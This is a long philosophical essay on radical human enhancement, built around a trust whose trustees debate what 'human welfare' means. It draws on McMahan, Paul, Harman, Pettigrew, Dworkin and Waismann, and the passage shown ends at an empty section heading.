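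Traditional perfectionists use the category "human" to determine what is good for someone. *Prudential Perfectionism* argues that this is arbitrary. In its example, Neanderthals have survived and live and work alongside humans. They are just as intelligent as humans, but the two species cannot interbreed. It would be absurd to say that two colleagues in this society had fundamentally different goods because one of them was a Neanderthal. This is a good argument against relying on species as such, but it doesn't show that a large difference in capacity would be irrelevant, because the example assumes that the two species have similar capacities.

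The paper proposes the category "valuer" instead. Roughly, valuers flourish when they have coherent, appropriate values and get what they value. Enhanced and baseline adults are both valuers, so enhancement would leave the standard unchanged. The paper puts infants in another category, perhaps "developing valuer", and this seems to bring back Lin's problem. When Baby first became a valuer, he would have no fulfilled values, and the pleasures that used to make his life good might no longer count.

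In *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Gilabert drops the idea of human nature. He holds that people fare well by developing and exercising their valuable capacities "in some appropriate overall schedule", whether or not other humans share those capacities. He suggests that we might have reason to give ourselves the night vision of cats or the sonar of dolphins. The schedule accounts for the idle month after the operation, since nobody has to use all her abilities at once. But Gilabert needs an independent judgement about which capacities are valuable, and the trustees may disagree about that.

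Martha Nussbaum's capability approach assesses what people are able to do and be, instead of how satisfied they feel. *We Can Flourish as More than Human* (Blackford, 2004) sets out Nussbaum's list of basic human capabilities, which includes being able to live a complete human life without dying prematurely, avoid useless pain, think and imagine, love and grieve, plan one's own life, and laugh and play. Most of these apply unchanged to enhanced people, but others depend on what is normal for a given kind of being. Death at 85 is not usually premature for an unenhanced human, but it would be for someone whose body could last 300 years.

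Blackford argues that cognitively enhanced people could flourish, but only by using their new capacities on projects that challenge them. The obvious reason is that they might otherwise get bored, which is bad on almost any theory of welfare. If he means that they would be worse off without such projects even if they never got bored, then he, like the variabilist, has to explain why.

### Whether the norm follows species, capacity or history

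Nussbaum uses a species norm to explain why a severe mental disability is tragic for a child, even though a chimpanzee with similar abilities has suffered no tragedy. *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (Grau, 2015) quotes her as writing that the norm, "duly evaluated", is the benchmark for whether a creature has decent opportunities to flourish.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan had already argued against norms of this kind in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*. He separates a being's level of well-being from its "fortune", his term for how that level compares with some relevant standard. A dog may have a lower level of well-being than most people and still be flourishing. To find out what sets the standard, he imagines the Superchimp, a chimpanzee genetically altered to have the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces its capacities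 to those of a normal chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees.

If we judge a being's fortune by the norm for its species, the Superchimp is no more unfortunate than its companions. McMahan thinks it clearly is more unfortunate, just as a human would be after a similar loss. Judging it by its present capacities doesn't explain this misfortune either, because it is doing about as well as its damaged brain allows. Its history has to count, so McMahan considers comparing its well-being with what its highest past capacities made possible. He then adds the potential a being was born with, because an infant whose brain damage stops all further development is unfortunate without having lost any capacity.

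McMahan also says that if someone's capacity for well-being increased but his actual state stayed the same, he would be worse off, by which he means worse off in fortune. Suppose the most the woman could hope for was 10 before her operation and is 20 now. Her level is still 7, as Lin would insist, but 7 out of 20 is a poorer result than 7 out of 10. This explains why someone who never uses an extraordinary new ability seems to be missing something, even though she has lost nothing.

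The potential of baseline humans is harder to determine. McMahan sees no sharp line between a drug that supplies a chemical a brain lacks and surgery that adds new tissue. If everything that technology could do for people counted as their potential, every baseline human would become unfortunate as soon as an enhancement clinic opened, and the fund would have a strong reason to pay for option C. McMahan wants to resist this conclusion. He thinks it would be good to become a higher being but no misfortune to remain the kind of being one is. But he admits that he cannot draw the line this view requires.

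McMahan has a second objection to species norms. If Superchimps bred until they outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, the norm would rise, and ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate although nothing in their lives had changed. McMahan calls this absurd, but Grau disagrees. Grau imagines a population of much more intelligent humans in which one child is born with what is now normal intelligence. He thinks she would suffer a tragic deprivation unless people came to see her as a different kind of human. He prefers to combine the two comparisons, so that someone can be deprived relative to her species, relative to her own potential, or both.

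McMahan partly agrees where humans are concerned. If you woke up to find that everyone else had been cognitively enhanced, you would be lonely and unable to compete, and you would have missed out on a great benefit they had all received. But if you lived in a small colony on a distant planet and only the people on Earth had changed, you would probably not think yourself unfortunate. The trustee who favours option A can use this point, because baseline humans living among enhanced people may need more help than before, even if their own minds and bodies have not changed.

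### Meeting the norm by lowering the nature

A standard that follows a being's nature is dangerous because trustees could meet it by making that nature worse. Suppose a man has a welfare of 7 and his capacities would allow 10. Brain damage then leaves him content, with a welfare of 4 and no capacity for more. Relative to his present capacities, he has gone from 70% to 100%. McMahan's appeal to history blocks this result because the man's 4 is still judged against the 10 he was once capable of. McMahan's own example is Bertrand Russell, who would be terribly unfortunate if a stroke reduced him to the well-being of a contented dog.

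History gives no such protection to people who never had greater capacities. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, hatcheries deprive lower-caste embryos of oxygen to stunt their intelligence, and conditioning makes them like their work. These embryos had greater potential, so McMahan can still call them unfortunate. But if designers chose genes that limited a child's potential to 4 from the start, she could reach 4 and count as fully flourishing. Under a species norm, she would count as badly off at first, but if such children became the majority, the norm would fall to match them, just as it rose with the Superchimps.

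Measuring the level of welfare itself would reveal the fall from 7 to 4. But the result also depends on the theory of welfare, because a hedonist would see no loss if the altered people enjoyed themselves as much as we do. The trustee who extends the commitment to descendants therefore needs to count goods besides pleasure or protect descendants' capacities directly. His colleague who judges by present-day standards can more easily solve the problem by keeping today's human capacities as a fixed minimum. The trustee who defers to later minds would also need such a minimum, at least for the capacities people use to judge how their lives are going.

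## Does being glad afterwards show that the change was good?

A fixed minimum of capacity would stop the trustees from making people easier to satisfy by making them less able. But an operation can raise all of a person's capacities and still change what she cares about. Suppose the trustees show an undecided applicant for option C a survey in which 95% of earlier recipients say they are glad they went ahead. This may not show that the change was good, because the operation may have caused the gladness directly. A drug whose only effect was to make people glad they had taken it would get the same survey result.

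### Choosing a life nobody can describe to you

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, asks readers to imagine that one painless bite would turn them into vampires. All their friends have already changed and love it, but the friends say that no human can understand what it is like. Readers can't choose by comparing the two lives, because they know only one of them. Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely solely on the friends, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

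According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and changes core features of her, such as her main preferences and goals. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time does only the former. Paul thinks having a first child does both, and a cochlear implant might do both for a man born deaf.

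In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The applicant for option C doesn't know what value to give enhanced life, and if she guesses, the operation may change how she values that life. Paul advises people to choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. That might satisfy the applicant, but it gives the trustees no reason to think the grant would promote her welfare.

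Several philosophers think this kind of ignorance is less of an obstacle than Paul suggests. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, similarly argues that a woman could decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what others tell her about its value. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, suggests that standard approaches to rational choice can handle cases in which a later event transforms the chooser.

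These replies work best when people keep their old values. Someone who looks into the box can then judge the experience by the standards she already had. If the box also changed people's standards so that they liked what they saw, they would all still report a good experience, but their reports would be much weaker evidence that it was good.

The survey's figure of 95% also may not apply to the hesitant applicant, because early recipients of option C were probably keener than she is. The encyclopedia uses invented figures to explain a similar point of Sarah Moss's. If half of all people who give birth find it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who may decline one can't assume that her own chance is 50%.

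### Agar's pod people

Agar is mainly concerned with changes in values. He calls a change transformative if it alters someone's mental or physical characteristics in a way that warrants a significant change in how they evaluate experiences, beliefs or achievements. Someone could therefore be pleased afterwards with a change that was a mistake by their earlier standards.

He illustrates this with the contented, emotionless pod people of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), none of whom would report regret if surveyed. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes them as keeping all their personal memories, finding life enormously better without rejection and failure, and setting out to convert everyone else.

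The reviewer notes the film's date and wonders whether Agar is repeating a familiar mistake. American anti-communists of the 1950s thought that an alien ideology had taken over their neighbours' minds. The reviewer imagines that Romans felt much the same about early Christians, and southern segregationists about civil rights campaigners. A segregationist whose daughter came to support integration might have said that she was no longer herself, and he would have been wrong to dismiss her opinion for that reason.

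The comparison is a good warning against treating unfamiliar values as a symptom. But unlike the pod people, the daughter can critically assess her new values. She can say what changed her mind, listen to objections and perhaps admit that she misses parts of her old life. The trustees should look for the same abilities in people who have had the operation. They should be more suspicious if none of thousands of recipients had any regrets than if 5% did.

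### Aspiration and adventure

Blackford points out that people often make transformative choices, such as training as doctors, joining the army or having children, knowing that their values will change. He thinks they can do so reasonably because their present values include some openness to change, even in those values themselves. Children generally want to grow up, even though they sense that adults have different priorities. Few people value keeping their values exactly as they are, though Agar's case would be easy to make if most did.

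Blackford uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure to explain why radical enhancement is still different. Someone who *aspires* is working towards values that she only partly grasps. A medical student doesn't yet see the world as a doctor does, but she has met doctors and has some idea of what she is aiming for. An *adventure* has no such definite goal. Callard's example is a young American who travels to Europe to "find herself". Blackford considers radical enhancement, which he calls "doubly unknown", a risky adventure at present because it would transform people and nobody has been through it.

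The applicant in the charter case is better off, since she can meet enhanced people. If she has always loved intricate music and wants to hear what they hear in it, she may be aspiring in Callard's sense. The first person to try a new procedure would still be an adventurer, and the trustees might reasonably ask for stronger safeguards before paying for it.

Societies can also change their values through their own choices. Blackford remarks that our ancestors might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos, if they had foreseen them. That is a reason to distrust an outright veto by the present generation. But those changes shaped the values of the people who now welcome them, so their approval has the same weakness as the recipients' survey. Blackford recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock. People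 would notice bad side effects during the pauses, but they would be less likely to notice a slow drift in values, because they would be judging by standards that earlier steps had already changed.

### Why reasonable gladness can still mislead

Being glad afterwards is often a good guide to whether a choice was right. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) describes a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. Harman realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. But she thinks the same reasoning goes wrong when a fourteen-year-old is deciding whether to conceive a child. The girl can correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad it existed, but it would still be better for her to wait until she was older.

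Harman identifies a principle, Reflection for Desires, that would make both pieces of reasoning good. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later prefer it, that the later preference will be reasonable, and that you will not be less informed or a worse judge at that time. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change over time.

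Preferences are different because they can reasonably depend on whom we love. The young mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer to have had her child. Before she conceives, she has no child to love, so this later preference gives her no reason to have one now. Harman therefore rejects the principle without calling the mother irrational. Her argument is more useful against option C than the story of the pod people because it applies even if enhanced people think clearly and are reasonably pleased.

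A person can also be glad afterwards whichever option she takes. If the girl waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad that she waited. Harman considers the suggestion that people should do whatever would make them *more* glad, and answers with the case of Mary, who has four children and can barely afford to support them. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be intensely glad to have had the fifth child, whereas if she decided against it, she would be only mildly satisfied that she had been sensible.

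Harman still regards expected gladness as a reason to believe that a choice is right, unless something defeats it. Her partial list of defeaters includes cases in which the gladness:

- would be unreasonable;
- would result from misleading evidence;
- would arise from love for and attachment to someone;
- would arise because the person could no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been.

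The last of these is the most serious problem for option C. A radically enhanced woman may be unable to imagine living an ordinary life, so it is unsurprising that she is glad not to be living one.

The trustees could test for some of this. If more people qualified for option C than the fund could afford, they could choose the recipients by lottery and later interview both the recipients and the losers. The recipients' gladness would be weak evidence for the operation if the losers were equally glad to have stayed as they were, but considerably better evidence if most of the losers still wished they had won. Harman discusses a similar principle, that you should do what you would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. None of her cases refutes it, though she leaves open whether some reasonable aversions could mislead people as reasonable attachments do.

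Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, reaches a similar conclusion about choices that people make for someone else. One of her examples is an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood, because it gave him a comical walk. The clown's approval does not justify what his father did. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that would follow from one course of action and ignore those that would follow from the others. If his father had spared his legs, the clown would presumably have been glad of that too.

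Howard and Harman disagree about a harder example, in which hearing parents must decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. Harman thinks deafness is worse for the child than hearing. Howard doubts this, and notes that many in the Deaf community would reject it. But Howard and Harman agree that the parents can't settle the question by predicting that they will be glad afterwards. This matters especially for trustees who want to enhance children, because a child has few settled values to consult and the operation would help to form them.

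Later regret can be as misleading as later gladness. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes an imaginary writer, Cheragh, whose literary standards will rise if she writes the novel she is planning. She will regret writing it because it won't meet her new standards, but she would also regret not writing it because it would have met her old ones. An enhanced person might likewise find that everything she did before the operation falls short of her new standards.

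### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change his values. He proposes treating such a decision somewhat like a group decision, where the group consists of the person's selves at different times. Each self has its own utilities, numbers that represent how much it values each outcome. The person gives each self a weight, adds up the weighted utilities and chooses the option with the highest total.

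Suppose the applicant's present self rates staying as she is at 6 and enhancing at 2. Her enhanced self would rate them at 1 and 9. If the present self has weight *w*, and the enhanced self has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- staying: 6*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 5*w*
- enhancing: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Enhancing scores higher than staying when 9 − 7*w* is greater than 1 + 5*w*, so *w* must be below two thirds. With equal weights, enhancing scores 5.5 and staying 3.5. The threshold depends only on how strongly each self prefers its favoured option. The present self prefers staying by 4 points and the enhanced self prefers enhancing by 8, so the present self needs twice the weight to break even. If the applicant is unsure how her values would change, she can include several possible later selves and also weight them by their probability.

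The method makes the disagreement between the trustees clear. The one who judges by present-day human standards sets *w* close to 1, and her colleague who defers to wiser minds would set it much lower. But the formula doesn't determine who is right. The applicant could weight each self by how long it lasts, in which case an enhanced self with 300 years ahead of it would almost always outweigh her present self. Or she could give less weight to selves with whom she shares fewer memories and intentions, in which case the more the operation changed her, the less weight her enhanced self would get. She must also decide how much weight to give her past selves. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician and now cares only about particle physics. Most people would tell her to study physics, but it is not obvious that her earlier self should get no weight.

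The two selves' utilities also need to be on a common scale. A self's utilities represent only how it ranks its options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Halving both of the enhanced self's ratings, to 0.5 and 4.5, would therefore represent its preferences equally well. The gap in favour of enhancing would shrink from 8 to 4, and the present self would then need only half the weight to break even. Pettigrew proposes a way of matching intervals on the different selves' scales. One could try to calibrate the scales with something both selves care about equally, such as avoiding a toothache. But if the operation changed how much a toothache bothered her, the comparison would be wrong, and she might have no way of noticing.

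Including the enhanced self in the calculation is just as questionable. If the applicant stays as she is, that self never exists, so nobody will ever rate her ordinary life 1. Suppose she counts only the selves that each option would actually produce, and that her tastes stay the same if she doesn't enhance. Staying then scores 6 whatever the weights are. Enhancing still scores 9 − 7*w*, so it wins only if *w* is below three sevenths. With equal weights, the recommendation changes from enhancing to staying, even though both selves' ratings are unchanged.

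According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The applicant may feel the same about her enhanced self, and so see its high rating as no benefit to her. The objection matters less to the trustees, who are third parties to both selves and routinely weigh other people's interests. But they would still have to decide whether the applicant as she is now would get any of the benefit.

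### What patients' ratings can show

Medical researchers have met the problem of the common scale in practice. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz published a model of "response shift", which they meant to explain how people adapt to serious illness and why their ratings of their quality of life can be hard to compare over time. A patient might give the same rating before and after becoming ill because little has changed, or because the question no longer means the same thing to him. Sprangers and Schwartz distinguished three ways in which this can happen:

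- His internal standards may change, so that pain he once called severe now seems moderate.
- His priorities may change, so that friendships matter more to him and his career matters less.
- His idea of what quality of life consists of may change.

Researchers can look for a change in standards with a "then-test", in which patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment. Suppose a man rates his tiredness at 5 out of 10 both before and after treatment, but now says his earlier tiredness was really a 3. A researcher would conclude that he has become more tired and has also changed his idea of what counts as tired. The test assumes that he remembers his earlier condition accurately, which he may not. It also helps little when a patient's priorities change. If a man used to care most about running and now cares most about his grandchildren, he hasn't misread a scale, and researchers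 can't use a second questionnaire to decide which of his priorities to use.

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported a well-known example in *The disability paradox*, also in 1999. They held semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected otherwise. Many interviewees spoke of finding a balance between body, mind and spirit and of their relationships with others. The interviews did not follow people from before they became disabled, so they can't show whether anyone's standards had shifted. They do show that outsiders are poor judges of lives they haven't lived. It would be unfair to dismiss the answers as adaptive preferences without evidence that people had cut down their wants to fit what they could get.

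Baseline trustees should therefore be slow to overrule enhanced people who say they are doing well. But a report that life is good doesn't show that it is better than the life the person would otherwise have had. Many of the people who described a good life with a disability might have said the same if they had not been disabled.

The third trustee's plan to question volunteers after reversing their enhancement has a related problem. Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues found in 2006 that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. The former patients may have forgotten how well they had adapted, or the current patients may have been making the best of things. Either way, having lived both with and without a colostomy did not give people a neutral view of the two, and a volunteer might change her opinion of enhanced life again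 once she had left it.

### When one person gives two answers

A Dutch case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004 comes closer to Agar's worry, because doctors could move a man between two mental states. He was 62 and had severe Parkinson's disease. Electrodes in his brain greatly improved his movement but also made him manic, which his doctors could not control by adjusting his treatment. While the stimulator was on, he was not competent to make decisions about his care. Turning it off restored his competence but left him so disabled that he would have had to live in a nursing home.

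The doctors asked him to decide while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it on, and to live in a psychiatric hospital as a result. His decision does not show that he approved of being manic, since the alternative was to be bedridden. The doctors consulted him with the stimulator off because he could understand the choice in that state, regardless of whether it was his original one. A trustee who followed their example would not automatically side with baseline humans. If the enhanced woman understands more than she used to, that is a reason to give her current view more weight.

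Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a case in which the change lasts. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She painted the same picture repeatedly and enjoyed mystery novels without keeping her place in them. Dworkin supposes that, before she became ill, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia. He thinks her doctors should respect it. He argues that people have "experiential interests" in enjoying themselves and "critical interests" in living a life they can regard as good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so Dworkin thinks her doctors should follow the view she formed while she was well.

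Dresser replied in 1995 that the woman in front of the doctors enjoys her life and has an interest in continuing it. She argued that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia will be like, and can't revise their decision after they find out. She also doubted that everyone cares about the shape of their whole life as much as Dworkin supposes. Her objection about ignorance applies strongly to enhancement, since a baseline human who signs a document about her enhanced life knows even less about that life than people know about dementia.

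Suppose the applicant asks the trustees to reverse her operation if she ever stops loving her family. Years later she stops, and when the trustees offer to reverse it, she refuses. Dworkin puts Margo's earlier wishes first only because Margo can no longer reconsider them. The enhanced woman still can, so his argument gives the trustees no right to overrule her, and Dresser's would support protecting the life she now enjoys. But before the operation, she is competent, loves her family, and may not want to risk losing that love. The trustees should give her fear much more weight then, because once she has changed, they will have no good reason to act on it.

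### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

The trustees could ask how the change came about instead of which self is right. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, suggesting self-determination as a starting point for judging whether a change in values is legitimate. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more freely she can slow, stop or redirect it.

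Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively to jazz for several weeks and goes to concerts until he begins to enjoy it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's case looks objectionable. Finley comes to love jazz because a recommendation system keeps showing him videos about it. Ammann thinks his case lies somewhere in between, since nobody coerced him but he did not really choose the change either.

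For the fund, the criterion favours enhancement in small steps, with time between them and a real chance to go back. The change into pod people fails the criterion because the aliens attacked people in their sleep, so we can explain what is wrong with it without assuming that human emotions are better than the pod people's.

The criterion is harder to apply to an operation that changes values all at once. The applicant can choose it freely, but she can't change course partway through. Afterwards she may be able to have it reversed but no longer want to. A right to turn back protects her only while she still has some of the values that would make her use it. Small steps reduce this problem but don't remove it, because each step may make the next more attractive.

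Self-determination isn't necessary for every good change, either. Parents teach a toddler to share long before she can direct her own moral education, and a man with severe depression may be unable to steer his recovery until treatment has begun to work. Ammann accepts that her criterion would sometimes rule out changes that seem good, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thinks giving it up would be riskier. Her criterion is a sensible limit on how people with power over others' minds may change their values, but whether a change is legitimate is a separate question from whether it does anyone good. Daniel could have freely spent those weeks teaching himself to love gambling, able to stop whenever he liked, without the change being good for him.

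## Do the words "human" and "welfare" keep their meaning as people change?

Suppose that a man in 1400 left money to supply the poor of his parish with "meat". The word then meant any food, so his executors could buy bread. Modern executors who insisted on beef would be using the word to mean something else. Suppose he also left the parish his gold, and a later executor discovered that one of the yellow lumps was iron pyrites. An executor who stopped counting it as gold would be correcting a mistake, not changing what "gold" meant.

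The fund's trustees have to decide which of these cases theirs resembles. Enhanced people now call themselves human and call their music part of their welfare. They may understand human welfare better than the founders did, or they may be using the same words for something else.

### How a word can outrun what its users know

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained why the gold case looks like a correction. On an older view, "gold" applies to whatever fits a description in speakers' heads, such as "heavy yellow metal". Kripke and Putnam thought that words for natural kinds, such as substances and species, work differently:

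1. Speakers attach the word to samples.
2. They intend it to apply to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that is.
3. Scientists find out what the nature is. For gold, it is having atomic number 79.
4. The discovery shows that some earlier uses were mistakes, although the meaning has stayed the same.

Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid is not water, and that it was not water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference. Many people seem to reason similarly about animals. *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023) describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman that included a striped zoo animal with the DNA of a donkey. In such cases, participants tended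 to deny that the animal was really a zebra.

If "human" works like "gold", the founders attached the word to the people around them, and it applies to anyone who shares those people's nature, whatever the founders believed about who is human. But chemists agree on what makes something gold, whereas biologists define species in several ways. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, point out that a good classification also depends on its purpose. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges.

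### Interbreeding, descent and moral standing

Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Infertile people still belong, because family ties and a nearly identical genome connect them to everyone else. He thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create reproductive barriers. Blackford objects that these barriers would be mainly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between different cultures or classes. Ageless people might marry mostly among themselves, much as rich people in Hollywood do, without separating completely from the wider population. But Blackford accepts that some changes to bodies or non-verbal communication could make people stop seeming human to us.

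Even a complete barrier to interbreeding would show only that there were now two species, and the trustees would still have to decide which of them the word "human" referred to. Biologists use the interbreeding test to explain why animals in the wild fall into mostly separate groups, and that purpose has little to do with deciding whom a charity should help.

A trustee could instead go by descent, and count as human anyone descended from the population the founders belonged to. Biologists classify birds as dinosaurs on this principle, because descendants never leave the group. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined humanity splitting in two, one part developing "a fully balanced humanity" and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Both parts would be human by descent. But the principle applies to whole branches of the tree of life, not to single species. Willi Hennig, who founded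 this method of classification, treated a species as ending when it splits, so after Bernal's split even the unmodified people would no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*. The trustee should therefore read "human" as the name of the whole branch. She would then have to count any descendants who had lost all capacity for thought and feeling, but the fund would spend nothing on them, since they would have no welfare to promote.

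In the evaluative sense of "human," descendants stay human as long as they have whatever gives a being human rights, regardless of ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces many superficial disagreements about enhancement to confusion between this sense and the biological one. Critics who call enhancement "dehumanizing" may be worried that people will lose the features that give them their moral status, and biologists can't relieve that worry by showing that everyone can still have children together.

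| Case | Interbreeding | Descent | Evaluative sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people who can have children with baseline humans | Human | Human | Human |
| Enhanced descendants who can't | A separate species | Human | Human |
| A person's mind copied onto a computer | Not human | Unclear | Probably human |
| An alien with a mind and a conscience like ours | Not human | Not human | Probably human |

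### When past use gives no answer

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann would have doubted that the founders had already chosen among these readings without noticing. In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", he imagines meeting a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only about nine inches tall. People have used the word "man" for centuries without needing to decide whether it covers such a being, so their usage doesn't settle the question. Waismann also asks about a person old enough to remember King Darius, who ruled Persia some 2,500 years ago. Radical life extension might eventually make such a long memory possible.

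He called this feature of words "open texture". As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a term has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. We can make a vague term like "tall" precise by agreeing that a tall man is at least 1.835 metres in height. But however carefully we define an empirical term, a case may turn up that raises a doubt we never thought of. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) contrasts empirical terms with "natural number", which mathematicians can define completely.

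Shapiro and Roberts discuss Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". People used to assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once doctors could separate the two roles, it became pointless to ask which woman was the "real" mother, because the word had developed when the question never came up. The founders of the fund made similar assumptions about "human". Everyone they met who had human parents also had a mind within the familiar range, could in principle have children with other humans, and had the same moral status as they did. Enhancement could produce people with some of these features but not others, and the founders had never needed to say which features mattered most.

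Followers of Kripke and Putnam could reply that there is an answer we don't know yet. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* similarly objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The reply works fairly well for gold. Waismann imagines a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and physicists could probably find out whether it has the same underlying nature as gold. But even if biologists told the trustees everything about an enhanced woman's genes, fertility and ancestors, the trustees would still have to ask which of these facts mattered to the charter. So Waismann seems to be right about "human".

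According to Shapiro and Roberts, people can deal with a new case by deciding it one way or the other, by letting the word have several senses, or by coining new words. "Posthuman" and "baseline human" are new words that make it easier to say what the trustees disagree about. But the trustees still have to decide for themselves whether "human" in an old document covers both groups, and they will decide badly if they forget what the charter is for.

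### One concept of welfare and many conceptions

"Welfare" is less like "gold", which people applied to samples before chemists discovered what those samples had in common. "Welfare" can keep the same subject because people can share a concept, which is a general idea, while holding different conceptions, which are particular accounts of what that idea involves.

John Rawls uses this distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People with opposed views of justice can agree on the concept, which is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They have different conceptions because they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Ronald Dworkin describes a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he would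 not limit his instruction to them. If one of his children later persuaded him that something he used to do was unfair, he could say that his instruction had covered it all along.

The founders' conception of welfare probably included good health and time with their families. The concept of welfare is broader and covers how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, note that philosophers standardly treat theories of well-being as competing accounts of a common subject. When Aristotle identified the good life with virtuous activity, he seems to have been making a substantial claim about what benefits us, which others could dispute. If hedonists meant pleasure by "welfare", and perfectionists meant the development of human nature, they would have nothing to argue about.

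Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's imaginary planet to show how evaluative words differ from "water". The people there also use words like "right" and "good" to decide what to do, but apply them by a different moral theory from ours. When they call an act right and we call it wrong, we think we disagree with them, whereas with "water" we would conclude that they were talking about something else. Similarly, an unenhanced man may judge lives by closeness to family and an enhanced woman may judge them by complexity. They really disagree about welfare as long as both use the word to work out what to want for people for their own sake.

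Stephen Darwall's account shows that even such a thin concept of welfare excludes quite a lot. He holds that a person's welfare is what we should want for her insofar as we care about *her*. A trustee who wanted an enhanced woman to have her music because it would impress visitors to the city would not be thinking about her welfare, whichever theory of welfare he held.

### Changing the subject

In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected to Rudolf Carnap's method of "explication", in which a philosopher replaces an inexact everyday concept with a more exact and useful one. One of Carnap's examples is replacing warmth with temperature. Strawson had no complaint about this as science, but he thought it changed the subject and would leave anyone puzzled by the ordinary concept still puzzled. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

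The trustees could easily make this mistake by redefining welfare as a score on a brain scan. They could then measure it precisely, but a woman who wanted to know whether enhancement would be good for her marriage, and whether that mattered more than her career, would learn very little from her score.

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen accepts that revising a word may change what it applies to, but he denies that this always changes the topic, because he thinks topics are coarser than meanings. Suppose a woman said in 1950 that marriage is hard work, and her granddaughter agrees with her today. The law now recognises marriages it didn't recognise then, but it would be pedantic to tell the granddaughter that she is discussing a different institution. This argument is convincing for modest changes, but the trustees can't use it to work out how much the meaning of "human" or "welfare"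 can change before the topic changes too.

Sally Haslanger suggests looking at what we need a concept for. In one of her examples, a school sends letters to "parents". The school needs to reach whoever looks after each child, so a grandmother raising her grandson should open the letter, even if the teachers would define a parent as a mother or father. Haslanger also argues that an improved definition may reveal what people were already talking about, as defining gold by its atomic number did. The founders presumably used "human" in the charter for people whose lives they wanted to go well, and it is hard to see how a better memory would remove anyone from that group.

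But people can describe the same purpose in different ways. The trustee who judges by present-day standards might say the founders wanted to help people like themselves, while her colleague would say they wanted to help people and whatever people became. Both descriptions fit everything the founders did, because they never met anyone to whom only one applied. Under Haslanger's approach, the trustees would argue about purposes instead of dictionary definitions, which is progress, but they could still disagree about what the founders' purpose was.

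### What experiments show about ordinary usage

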